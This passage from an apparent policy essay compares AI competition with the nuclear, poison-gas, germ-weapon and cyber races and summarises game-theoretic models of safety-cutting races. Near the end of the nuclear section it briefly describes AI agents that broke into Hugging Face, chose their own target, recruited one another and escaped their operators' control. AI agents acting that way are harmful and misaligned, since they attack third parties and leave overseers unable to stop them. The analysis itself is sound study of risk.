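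The high alert created dangers that neither leader knew about. On the night of 25 October, a guard at a military base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which triggered alarms at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the alarm ordering fighters to take off instead. The pilots knew there would be no drills during the crisis, so they assumed that war had begun. They were moving their nuclear-armed aircraft towards the runway when Duluth reported the mistake and an officer drove out to stop them.

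Two days later, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. The American crews did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the exhausted captain wanted to fire it, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, persuaded him not to. Surviving members of the submarine's crew disagreed about how close he came to firing it.

The two governments' messages had also taken hours to arrive during the crisis. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the hotline. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, uses this as a warning, since the governments took a cheap and obvious precaution only after a near disaster.

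In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could agree quickly because they had been negotiating since the 1950s and because each side could detect such tests from outside the other's territory. They left out underground tests because they had never agreed on inspections for them. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but both superpowers carried out more tests after it than before.

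Soviet leaders also learned from the crisis that the weaker side has to back down. A Soviet diplomat told an American counterpart that the United States would never be able to do this to the Soviet Union again. By 1983 the Soviet arsenal was nearly 11 times as large as in 1962. Cuba was only one cause of this growth, because some of the missile programmes were older than the crisis and Khrushchev's successors had other reasons to want a large force. The United States also kept building, and in the first five years after the crisis it added more warheads than the Soviet Union, about 5,700 compared with 5,000.

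The years from 1967 to 1983 don't fit Richardson's equations very well. The US stockpile fell by a quarter, mostly because the armed forces retired older short-range weapons, while the Soviet stockpile more than quadrupled. The US cuts were less reassuring than they look, because the United States was also putting several warheads on each of its long-range missiles.

### The alarms of 1983

By 1983 Soviet intelligence officers had spent two years looking for signs of a surprise American attack, on orders from leaders who seriously feared one. The United States was expanding its forces, planning a defence against missiles and about to place new missiles in Europe that could reach Soviet targets within minutes. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board.

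Just after midnight on 26 September, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He thought it odd that anybody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he knew the system was new and unreliable, and the ground radars showed nothing. He reported the warning as a false alarm. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket exhaust. The Soviet Union had put the system into service the year before with some faults still unfixed.

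Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have reached the same conclusion, though they would have had even less time to decide. Both sides had so many accurate missiles that each could imagine the other destroying most of its land-based force in one strike, so each kept missiles ready to fire on warning.

In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. The Soviet Union put some aircraft in Eastern Europe on alert. Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders believed an attack was coming. Reagan was surprised to learn how frightened they were, and he began to speak more about avoiding war.

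The immediate results were poor. Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on missiles in Europe that same month, and the Soviet arsenal grew for another three years. Researchers who looked only at the two years after the alarms, as Birkland usually does with disasters, would conclude that the warning had failed. The breakthrough depended on Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985 and wanted to spend less on weapons. In 1987 he and Reagan agreed to scrap all their intermediate-range land-based missiles. In 1991 the START treaty limited each side to 6,000 deployed long-range warheads, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Total Inventory* (2017). The alarms probably made Reagan readier to deal with Gorbachev, but they might have changed very little without him.

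Even these treaties did not require anyone to destroy warheads, as Kristensen and Norris point out. Still, by 2023 the US stockpile was 88 per cent below its peak. But the danger remains. *Estimated Global Nuclear Warhead Inventories, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) counts about 2,100 warheads on high alert. *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, 2026) reports that five countries enlarged their arsenals in 2025.

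### Did the race keep the peace?

A defender of the race can point out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, by the film-maker and political scientist Charles Ferguson (2026), credits the whole Cold War system of alliances, treaties, early warning and deterrence with this. The Soviet Union and China fought over their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought in 1999, so Ferguson isn't quite right that nuclear powers have never fought each other directly. But all four countries stopped well short of full-scale war, and fear of nuclear weapons is a plausible reason.

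The race may also have been safer than a lasting American monopoly. In the late 1940s some Americans called for a preventive war against the Soviet Union, and a president less restrained than Truman might have agreed. The idea became far less attractive once the Soviet Union could retaliate. But Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South within months of the first Soviet nuclear test, and Soviet records suggest that having the bomb made him bolder. A false alarm like Petrov's was also possible only because both sides had nuclear weapons.

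The long peace is weaker evidence that the nuclear risk was low than it seems. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 per cent a year, the world would still have had about a 66 per cent chance of avoiding one between the first Soviet test and the end of the Soviet Union. At 3 per cent a year, the chance would have been 28 per cent. Survival rules out very high risks, but it doesn't show whether the system was safe or the world was lucky.

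Deterrence does not need tens of thousands of warheads. Britain's arsenal peaked at about 500, and few people thought it safe to attack Britain. The race did produce some weapons that made deterrence more stable. Submarines and underground silos were hard to destroy, so their owners had less need to fire in a hurry. By Glaser's test, these were sound responses to Sputnik, but flying hydrogen bombs over North Carolina and building missiles to close a gap that did not exist were not.

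### How far the comparison with AI holds

None of the five shocks was an early, flawed attack. Hiroshima was a successful attack, and the Soviet test and Sputnik were demonstrations. Sputnik most resembles the 2026 news about Mythos, which also frightened governments by revealing what a rival country could do. The attack on Hugging Face is more like the 1983 shock, because a victim could mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack.

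Niall Ferguson's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), a working paper from Stanford's Hoover Institution, likens the present to the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949. The paper cites Anthropic's estimate that others would match Mythos within 6 to 18 months, so the monopoly could be much shorter this time. Ferguson fears that China might take control of Taiwan's trade, and with it the factories that make the most advanced chips, before the United States can use its lead in a cyberattack.

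Ferguson therefore argues for détente now, including an agreement between the United States and China to stop models as powerful as Mythos from spreading. He writes that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up, whereas China needs to talk because it is behind and vulnerable. But Stalin was also behind and vulnerable, and he responded with a crash programme to build a bomb. The 1963 test ban is better evidence for Ferguson's argument. The Soviet Union still had far fewer warheads than the United States, but it signed because the treaty was easy to check and did not lock in American superiority. China might accept a narrow AI agreement that met the same conditions, such as a channel for reporting runaway agents, long before it would accept one that kept its models permanently weaker.

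The missile gap has a close parallel in AI. Ferguson thinks news reports almost certainly exaggerated AI's importance in the 2026 American attack on Iran, and almost certainly frightened America's adversaries anyway. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell what AI could do in war. He concedes that the US government has little control over this, because companies have strong reasons to exaggerate to attract investment. In 1960, an air force, a presidential candidate and a boastful rival exaggerated Soviet missile strength. Militaries, politicians and rival countries exaggerate AI too, and the stock market adds another incentive.

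Nuclear weapons became countable only with effort. Sarah Kreps calls them "visible, and countable", in contrast to AI, which is mostly software, but in 1958 nobody in Washington could count Soviet missiles, which is why the estimate was so wrong. Satellites later made it possible to count silos and bombers, though not warheads in storage. Brundage hopes to do something similar for AI by tracking data centres and advanced chips, which few companies can make. That would show how much computing power a country had but, unlike a count of silos, not what it was for.

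Charles Ferguson is much more pessimistic. He argues that an AI treaty would be nearly impossible to verify reliably because governments can hide or falsify software and training data, and that the parts of AI weapons, including freely available models, have already spread too widely to control. His argument is strongest against a ban on AI drones or hacking tools. A limit on the largest training projects would be easier to check, though still harder than the test ban, because data centres don't produce fallout that other countries can detect.

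AI also differs from nuclear weapons in who builds it. In 1950 Truman could decide whether the United States would build a hydrogen bomb because the government owned the whole programme. A president who wanted to stop frontier AI development would have to stop private companies. Nuclear technology started as a weapon and later generated electricity, whereas AI was already a commercial product when armed forces began to adopt it in earnest, so restraint would cost far more people money.

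Finally, AI agents can act on their own, unlike bombs. The Goldsboro bombs could have exploded by accident, but they could not have looked for another target, and in the other near misses a person still had to decide to fire. The agents that broke into Hugging Face chose their own target and recruited one another. Deterrence would do little to stop such agents, because they have no cities to lose. The hotline would also be less useful. A leader who had launched one missile by mistake could tell the other side that no more were coming, but a leader who had lost control of AI agents could not honestly promise that there would be no more attacks.

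## Chemical, biological and cyber weapons after their first shocks

Poison gas, germ weapons and destructive software are closer to the AI case than the Hiroshima bomb is. Many early attacks with these weapons were botched, yet governments still rushed to copy some of them. Hiroshima is a poor guide to how governments react to a weapon that only partly works, because that attack succeeded.

### Poison gas at Ypres and Loos

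On 22 April 1915, German soldiers near the Belgian town of Ypres opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas over French and Algerian troops. Men choked or ran, and a gap of about four miles opened in the Allied line. Germany had no large reserve ready to exploit it, because its commanders saw the attack mainly as a trial of the weapon and a distraction from their plans in the east. German infantry advanced a couple of miles and stopped at nightfall, wary of walking into their own gas. Allied troops closed the gap, and Germany never took the town.

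Germany had lost the advantage of surprise and started a contest at a disadvantage, because the wind in Flanders usually blows from the west, towards what were then the German trenches. In 1899 Germany had agreed not to fire shells designed only to spread poisonous gas, and it now argued that cylinders were not shells. Armies had already tried tear gas, and *Drugs as Chemical Weapons* argues that this made the later use of lethal gas seem legal.

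Britain replied with chlorine at Loos five months later, on 25 September. In places the wind was too weak or blew the wrong way, and the gas drifted back, injuring more than 2,000 British soldiers but killing very few. The offensive failed to break through, and the British suffered about 59,000 casualties.

Commanders kept using gas after the poor results of these two battles because they blamed faults they thought they could fix. They moved from cylinders to shells, which depended less on the wind. Once soldiers had masks, chemists looked for gases that would get through them. In December 1915 Germany used phosgene against British troops. It killed a higher share of its victims than chlorine did, and they often seemed well at first, as *Chemical Warfare Through the Ages* explains. In July 1917 Germany introduced mustard gas, which burns the skin, so a mask alone was no longer enough. The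 French were firing mustard gas back within a year, and the British soon after.

*Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Grunden and Tuovinen, 2025) lists France, Britain, Russia, Austria-Hungary, Italy and the United States among the countries that followed Germany into chemical warfare in the First World War. The main powers made more than 200,000 tons of chemical agents, according to *Overall View of Chemical and Biochemical Weapons*, but never got the breakthrough they wanted. *Trauma-toxicology* puts the toll at about 90,000 deaths and 1.3 million other casualties. The deaths were roughly 1 per cent of the war's military deaths. No government could sensibly have gone without gas once its enemy had it, yet the race left all of them worse off.

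### What the Geneva Protocol left legal

After Ypres, governments took ten years to agree a general ban on using chemical and biological weapons in war, the Geneva Protocol of June 1925. It did not restrict researching, making, owning or selling them, and it provided for no inspections. It protected only countries that had joined, and in practice only until one of them used gas first. Grunden and Tuovinen therefore treat it as little more than a promise not to use these weapons first. Japan did not ratify it until 1970, and the United States did not until 1975. A similar AI agreement would ban attacks but still allow everyone to build the systems for carrying them out.

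By the 1930s, most major powers were again producing poison gas in large quantities. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935, and Japan used chemical weapons in China more than 2,000 times. Japan also used biological weapons. Shiro Ishii, the army doctor behind them, got the idea from a Japanese report on the Geneva Protocol. He reasoned that nobody would ban a weapon that didn't work. A ban can therefore draw attention to a weapon's potential, much as Anthropic drew attention to Mythos's capabilities by withholding it.

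Britain began work on germ weapons in 1936, after intelligence reports that Germany was developing them. Germany never made them a priority. The mistake resembles the missile gap, though in this case a small German programme did exist.

European armies did not use gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War, although Germany had new nerve agents that its enemies lacked. Grunden and Tuovinen think Hitler held back because he feared retaliation or because the weapons were awkward to use. If so, the stocks on both sides probably did more than the treaty to keep gas off the battlefield.

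### The Soviet programme that grew after the ban

The largest germ-weapons build-up in history began just as governments were agreeing to ban such weapons. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in November 1969, and in April 1972 both superpowers signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, making and keeping germ weapons. But according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Soviet leadership had approved a huge expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971. That programme may have employed up to 60,000 people. The treaty provided no way to detect violations, because the superpowers had removed on-site inspections from the British draft.

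Some Soviet weapons scientists believed they were catching up with the United States. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) reports that all the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed had to attend KGB briefings, where officers told them that the American programme had never stopped. In 1972 the Soviet health minister visited a former American weapons site that was becoming a cancer laboratory, and complained that the visit was superficial. In 1970 a US Army journal had printed an article speculating about weapons that would harm only certain ethnic groups. Soviet officers probably read it as American policy, because a Soviet military journal would hardly have printed such an article without official approval.

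The United States also encouraged the mistake. The FBI and the army had been using a double agent to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they sent messages claiming that the germ-weapons programme was continuing in secret. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history calls the deception "a horrendous mistake", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports their view that Soviet officials seem to have increased anthrax production because they wrongly believed the Americans were doing the same.

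The false belief probably wasn't the main cause, though. The Soviet Union had started its programme in 1928, when, according to Leitenberg, no other country had one. In the early 1970s Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biologist who advised the Soviet leadership, wanted money for modern genetics and found that he could get it by offering weapons. "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support," he supposedly said, though Zilinskas isn't sure the quotation is genuine. The American deception doesn't appear in the Soviet documents that Leitenberg obtained, but these date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision, so its absence doesn't prove much.

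The Soviet Union was racing alone, against a rival that its officials had partly imagined. The United States, meanwhile, was not racing, and *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) describes how Western governments closed intelligence desks, cut budgets and stopped looking for germ weapons.

### The leak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. Workers had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and not replaced it, and the machines ran for several hours without it, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

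A Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt broke the story of the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak in October 1979. The 1980 report in the State Department's *Intelligence Assessment* found a "high probability" that the Soviet Union still had an active weapons programme at the site, though the State Department thought the evidence for current production inadequate. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) recounts how the CIA asked the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson to check its case. Meselson doubted it, and as late as 1988 he found the Soviet explanation plausible. He changed his mind after Russia let his team into the city in 1992. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the site.

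Outsiders took 15 years to establish what had happened, compared with days for the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI admitted. The Soviet government knew what its plant made and protected the programme, moving anthrax production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, where a new plant could make an estimated 300 tons in 220 days. The United States responded with accusations but did not restart its own offensive programme.

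### The anthrax letters of 2001

In September and October 2001, somebody mailed envelopes of anthrax spores to American media companies and two senators. The spores killed five people and made 17 others ill, and about 10,000 more took antibiotics as a precaution. The sender had made high-quality spores but undercut the attack by warning readers in the enclosed notes, two of which included advice to take penicillin.

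The notes in the 2001 anthrax letters carried the date of the 11 September attacks and praised Allah. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, reminded the UN Security Council of the letters as he held up a small vial and argued that Iraq was a threat. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), however, traces the spores to a single flask at a US Army research institute in Maryland and concludes that Bruce Ivins, the scientist who kept the flask, sent the letters alone. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. Reviewers for the National Academies warned that it was difficult to measure statistically how strongly the spores matched the flask.

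The government had begun to spend heavily long before it knew any of this. Gottron and Shea's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* (2009) says the attacks of that autumn led to more biodefence funding and a drive to build laboratories. *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, dates the expansion of laboratories for dangerous germs to the 1990s and says it accelerated after the letters. According to the GAO, the number of laboratories at the highest safety level rose from 5 before the attacks to 15 by 2007, including at least one still being planned. The number of registered laboratories at the top two levels combined rose from 1,362 in 2008 to 1,495 in 2010.

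The auditors argued that more laboratories meant more risk for the country as a whole. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one accident would be about 5 per cent with 5 laboratories and 14 per cent with 15. To offset this increase, the risk at each laboratory would have to fall by about two-thirds. The White House science office disputed that the risk, or even the number of laboratories, had increased. The calculation also excludes the benefits of laboratories, which produce vaccines and treatments. But nobody in the government had worked out how many laboratories the country needed, so nobody could say whether the benefits of the extra ones were worth the risk.

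If the Justice Department is right that Bruce Ivins sent the 2001 anthrax letters, the attack came from within the American biodefence programme, and the government responded by giving more people access to dangerous germs.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the race that didn't happen

On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, released the nerve agent sarin on five trains on the Tokyo underground. They killed 13 people and sent more than 5,000 to hospital. A well-made weapon could have killed far more, but the cult's sarin was impure and its members let it leak from punctured plastic bags.

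No government responded to the 1995 Tokyo sarin attack by building chemical weapons. Sarin was more than 50 years old, so the attack taught armies nothing new about it, and Japan could deal with the attackers by arresting them. Countries had already signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993. Unlike the Geneva Protocol, it bans making and keeping the weapons and provides for inspections. Japan ratified it within months of the attack. In Kingdon's terms, the policy window opened when a solution was ready, and the superpowers had already lost interest in the weapon. The United States started training police and firefighters to respond to chemical attacks, a defensive measure that didn't threaten other countries.

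Aum killed more people than the anthrax letters but led to a much smaller build-up. The letters came just after the 11 September attacks, one reached a Senate office building, and nobody knew who had sent them.

### Stuxnet, WannaCry and NotPetya

In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm (a program that spreads by itself) that had damaged machines at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially admitted making it. It probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, which Iran replaced fairly quickly. It also spread to roughly 100,000 computers, most of them far from any nuclear plant, which led to its discovery. Anyone could then analyze its code and see how to damage physical machinery with software.

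Iran expanded its hacking partly in response to Stuxnet and partly because, after the mass protests of 2009, the government wanted hackers to use against its own citizens. In 2012 Iran was probably behind an attack that wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. American prosecutors later charged seven Iranians over attacks on dozens of US banks between 2011 and 2013. In a leaked 2013 briefing, American intelligence linked the Aramco attack to an earlier one on Iran's oil industry and warned that Iran was learning from what others did to it.

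In April 2017 an unidentified group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it. On 12 May somebody used one of the tools to spread WannaCry, a worm that locked computers and demanded payment. It reached about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of England's hospital trusts. The worm shut itself down if it could reach a certain web address, which the attackers had made the silly mistake of leaving unregistered. A British researcher registered it for about $10 that same day. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea for the attack.

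Six weeks later, Russian military intelligence used the same tool in NotPetya, a worm it distributed through a Ukrainian accounting program. The worm crippled much of Ukraine and spread abroad, where it shut down the Danish shipping company Maersk and hit Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

A cyber arms race was already under way before these outbreaks, so they did not start one the way Ypres did. The United States and its allies responded by imposing sanctions and charging individual hackers. In 2018 the United States also loosened its rules for offensive cyber operations, although Russian interference in the 2016 election probably influenced that decision more. The White House had shown a little restraint in November 2017, when it published its rules for deciding when to tell software makers about flaws that government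 agencies had found.

The NSA collected its hacking tools to keep the United States ahead, but North Korea and Russia both used them. A company or government that builds a powerful hacking model runs the same risk if thieves copy it.

### How more defence can make attack more rewarding

Gas masks saved many soldiers, but they also gave chemists a reason to invent gases that got past them. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, builds a model of AI and computer security around this effect. An attacker chooses how much AI to use, *a*, and a defender chooses how much to use, *d*. The chance that the attacker breaks in is:

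q = q₀h / [q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds)]

Here q₀ is the chance of a break-in when neither side uses AI. The attacker's AI makes attacks h times as powerful, δ is the value of each unit of the defender's AI, and s measures how much useful information the defender has about attacks. When the attacker uses more AI, h rises and δ falls. The fall in δ, called the adversarial discount, happens because attackers study the defences they meet and learn to get round them.

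Bono then compares what each side gains from a little more AI. The ratio R divides the attacker's gain (the rise in q) by the defender's gain (the fall in q). With h′ and δ′ for the rates at which h and δ change as the attacker adds AI, it works out as:

R = h′(1 + δds)/(hδs) + |δ′|d/δ

The first term comes from stronger attacks. The second, which Bono calls the erosion premium, comes from spoiling the defences. It grows in proportion to *d* and is zero if the defender has no AI to spoil.

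The table below uses invented values chosen for easy arithmetic: h = √(1 + a), δ = 4/(1 + a), s = 1 and q₀ = 0.5. The attacker's AI stays at a = 3. Gains are in percentage points per extra unit of AI.

| Defender's AI (d) | Chance of a break-in | Attacker's gain | Defender's gain | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 2.8 | 22.2 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 50% | 6.3 | 12.5 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 33% | 6.9 | 5.6 | 1.25 |
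| 5 | 25% | 6.3 | 3.1 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 17% | 4.9 | 1.4 | 3.50 |

More defence makes break-ins less likely in every row. But as *d* rises from 0 to 3, the attacker's reward for adding AI more than doubles. Beyond *d* = 3 the reward falls, because the defences are so strong that spoiling some of them helps little. R keeps rising only because the defender's gains shrink faster, so a high R is not a reason to cut defences. The attacker will also respond to stronger defences, and if it raises *a* from 3 to 8 while the defender stays at *d* = 3, the chance of a break-in goes back up from 33 to 56 per cent.

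Unlike Richardson's equations, this model has no runaway race if there is only one point at which neither side wants to change its spending. Neither side will spend more than it stands to win or lose, so the contest settles at that point, though both sides may still be spending heavily.

Information may help defenders more than extra AI does. If a defender with a fixed team watches 100 systems and learns nothing on one that helps with another, R at the start of the race is 100 times as high as it would be with one system. If every system benefits fully from what the defender learns on the others, the number of systems does not affect R. Even a 10 per cent benefit cuts the factor from 100 to about 9. Bono argues, on economic grounds rather than from the equations, that after an attack organisations will probably buy too much protection of their own, some of which only diverts attackers to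 other organisations, and share too little of what they know.

The model is theoretical and uses no data. It also assumes that each side either attacks or defends, whereas an intelligence agency does both, often with the same software. For a contest between states, it probably understates how much one side's defensive spending would provoke the other.

### Seven cases compared

| Case | Who was responsible | How it fell short | Did rivals speed up? | Did the response add danger? |
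|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ypres, 1915 | Germany | No reserves to use the gap | Yes, within months | Yes, deadlier gases on all sides |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Soviet weapons plant, by accident | A missing filter exposed a secret programme | No | Yes, a large new Soviet plant |
| Aum Shinrikyo, 1995 | A cult | Impure sarin, crude release | No | No |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | US Army scientist, according to the Justice Department | Notes warned the victims | No clear sign | Probably, through more laboratories |
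| Stuxnet, found 2010 | Probably the US and Israel | Spread too far and gave itself away | Yes, Iran | Yes, attacks on companies and banks |
| WannaCry, 2017 | North Korea, according to the US and UK | An off switch that anyone could use | No clear sign | Little sign of it |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Russia | Spread worldwide, even back to Russia | Partly, for mixed reasons | Unclear |

The two clearest build-ups came after one state attacked another that expected more attacks and could make similar weapons itself. How well an attack was carried out doesn't predict whether others will build similar weapons. Germany failed to exploit the surprise of its gas attack at Ypres, and Aum Shinrikyo used its sarin ineffectively, but only Germany had imitators. Aum was a cult whose members the police could arrest, and governments had already agreed to give up chemical weapons.

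The anthrax letters fit this pattern less well. No foreign state sent them, yet the United States built up its defences for years, partly because it didn't know who was responsible. The Soviet programme fits even less well, since it grew without any attack. A government can start building a weapon without an attack if it wants one or merely believes that its rival has one.

Seven cases are far too few to establish a rule, and they aren't independent, since WannaCry and NotPetya used the same stolen tool. Anyone who knows how each case ended can also find a factor that seems to explain it. Worse, these cases are in the table because people remember them. In 1984 an Indian guru's followers in Oregon put salmonella in restaurant salad bars and made 751 people ill. Health officials at first blamed poor hygiene, and the attack led to no build-up anywhere. Rivals clearly sped up in two of the seven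 cases in the table, and adding three forgotten cases like the Oregon one would make that two of ten.

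## Why competitors cut safety: models of a race

Historical cases differ in too many ways to show why some attacks led to races and others did not. In a mathematical model, a researcher can change one thing, such as how much two rivals dislike each other, and keep everything else the same. Richardson's equations describe only how fast rivals arm. Newer models add the risk that the technology goes wrong and harms everyone, including whoever built it.

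### Two teams and a precipice

The best-known of these models comes from *Racing to the precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams race to build a very powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Taking more care slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins and switches on its AI. If its safety level is 0.4, there is a 40 per cent chance that all goes well and a 60 per cent chance of a disaster that hits every team.

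A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind a rival winning safely, and when e is 1, it thinks that is as bad as a disaster.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) restates the solution for two teams that know each other's capabilities. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, and the laggard's is the leader's safety level multiplied by one minus enmity. If the leader is 0.2 ahead and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4, the laggard chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent.

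The leader would like to be more careful, but the laggard would then overtake it. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the laggard could win by choosing just under 0.3, which would give it nearly a 30 per cent chance of a safe victory. Losing would be worth only 0.25 to the laggard, so it would take that chance. When the leader chooses 0.4, the laggard gets a payoff of 0.2 whether it overtakes or not, and the leader keeps its place.

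| Leader's lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 80% |

If the teams are exactly level and there is any enmity at all, both abandon safety completely and disaster is certain.

Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can make disaster more likely, especially when cutting corners matters more than skill for winning the race. They found that information about capabilities can also raise the risk. Teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, can't tell when the race is close, so they have less reason to take risks with safety.

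### Luck and secrecy

In that model the highest score always wins, which is a strong assumption about research. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability:

e^(mk₁) / [e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)]

Here e is the mathematical constant, not enmity. The number m is decisiveness, or how reliably a higher score leads to victory. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1, 77 per cent if m is 6 and 98 per cent if m is 20. When m is low, cutting safety does little to improve a state's chance of winning, so states are careful.

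Luck also affects whether states are safer knowing each other's capabilities. They may relax if they find they are far apart, or panic if they find they are close. In a high-enmity example from Emery-Xu and colleagues, openness is more dangerous than secrecy only when m is above about 6. At lower values, where luck matters more, openness is safer. Nobody has measured m for AI, so governments can't use the model to decide whether to publish what they know about a rival's AI.

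They also test the idea on history, with mixed success. South Africa's nuclear programme fits: it secretly assembled its first weapon in 1979 and had six by 1990, and no rival raced to match it. They attribute the American missile build-up of the late 1950s to a large gap that the United States wrongly believed existed, and the space race to a small gap that everyone could see. But both races began at about the same time between the same two countries, and the model can be made to fit almost any case if its users decide afterwards which gaps were large.

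In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. In one extension, the loser's tests are dangerous too, and both sides take less care because neither gets the full benefit of its own caution. This extension seems especially relevant to AI because AI companies all run risky systems before anybody has won.

### When safer technology doesn't help

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models a race in which states can also wait until they understand a technology better. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or too weak to have much chance of winning, waits unless it catches up. A capable and very hostile laggard cuts corners to get ahead, so the shared risk falls if it catches up.

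The paper also explains how safety research can backfire. Suppose a state chooses a cautious system with a 2 per cent chance of disaster over a more powerful one with a 20 per cent chance. Researchers then halve the powerful system's risk, and the state decides that 10 per cent is tolerable and switches, so the risk to everyone rises fivefold. Economists call this risk compensation. If the state had already been using the powerful system, the same research would have halved the risk. Safety research is therefore most likely to disappoint when it makes competitors willing to use a system they had considered too dangerous.

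### Three companies and a prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the Texas A&M economist Li Gan builds a numerical model of a race between AI companies. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company uses 5 per cent of its computing power for safety research, chooses a share for research into stronger AI, and uses the rest to serve customers. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the companies choose.

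The hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe could happen. It comes partly from using powerful systems and partly from training stronger ones. Safety knowledge reduces both, and a year of safety research at the normal pace cuts all later hazard by almost two-thirds. Delay therefore lets companies reach each level of capability knowing more about safety, but it also keeps dangerous systems around for longer. With Gan's numbers, the benefit of knowing more outweighs the harm from longer exposure.

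A catastrophe would destroy all three companies, but each counts only its own loss. If a month's delay by one company would save each of the three $1 billion in expected losses, the industry gains $3 billion, but the company that waits gains only $1 billion. That company also bears the whole cost of waiting, including a worse chance at a commercial prize that only one of them will win. In Gan's baseline, a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

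A racing company accepts another month of delay only if this cuts the total hazard by at least:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate (how much less a reward is worth if it comes a month later), κ is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value at the end. With three companies, r at 0.25 per cent, κ at 0.075 and π at a half, the first term is 0.75 per cent and the second is 7.5 per cent, for a total of about 8.3 per cent. A common rule delays every company equally, so none gains or loses a place and the whole industry's losses count. Under such a rule, the delay would be worthwhile for a cut of just 0.25 per cent.

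| | Computing power spent on stronger AI | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but speed doesn't affect who gets the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
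| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

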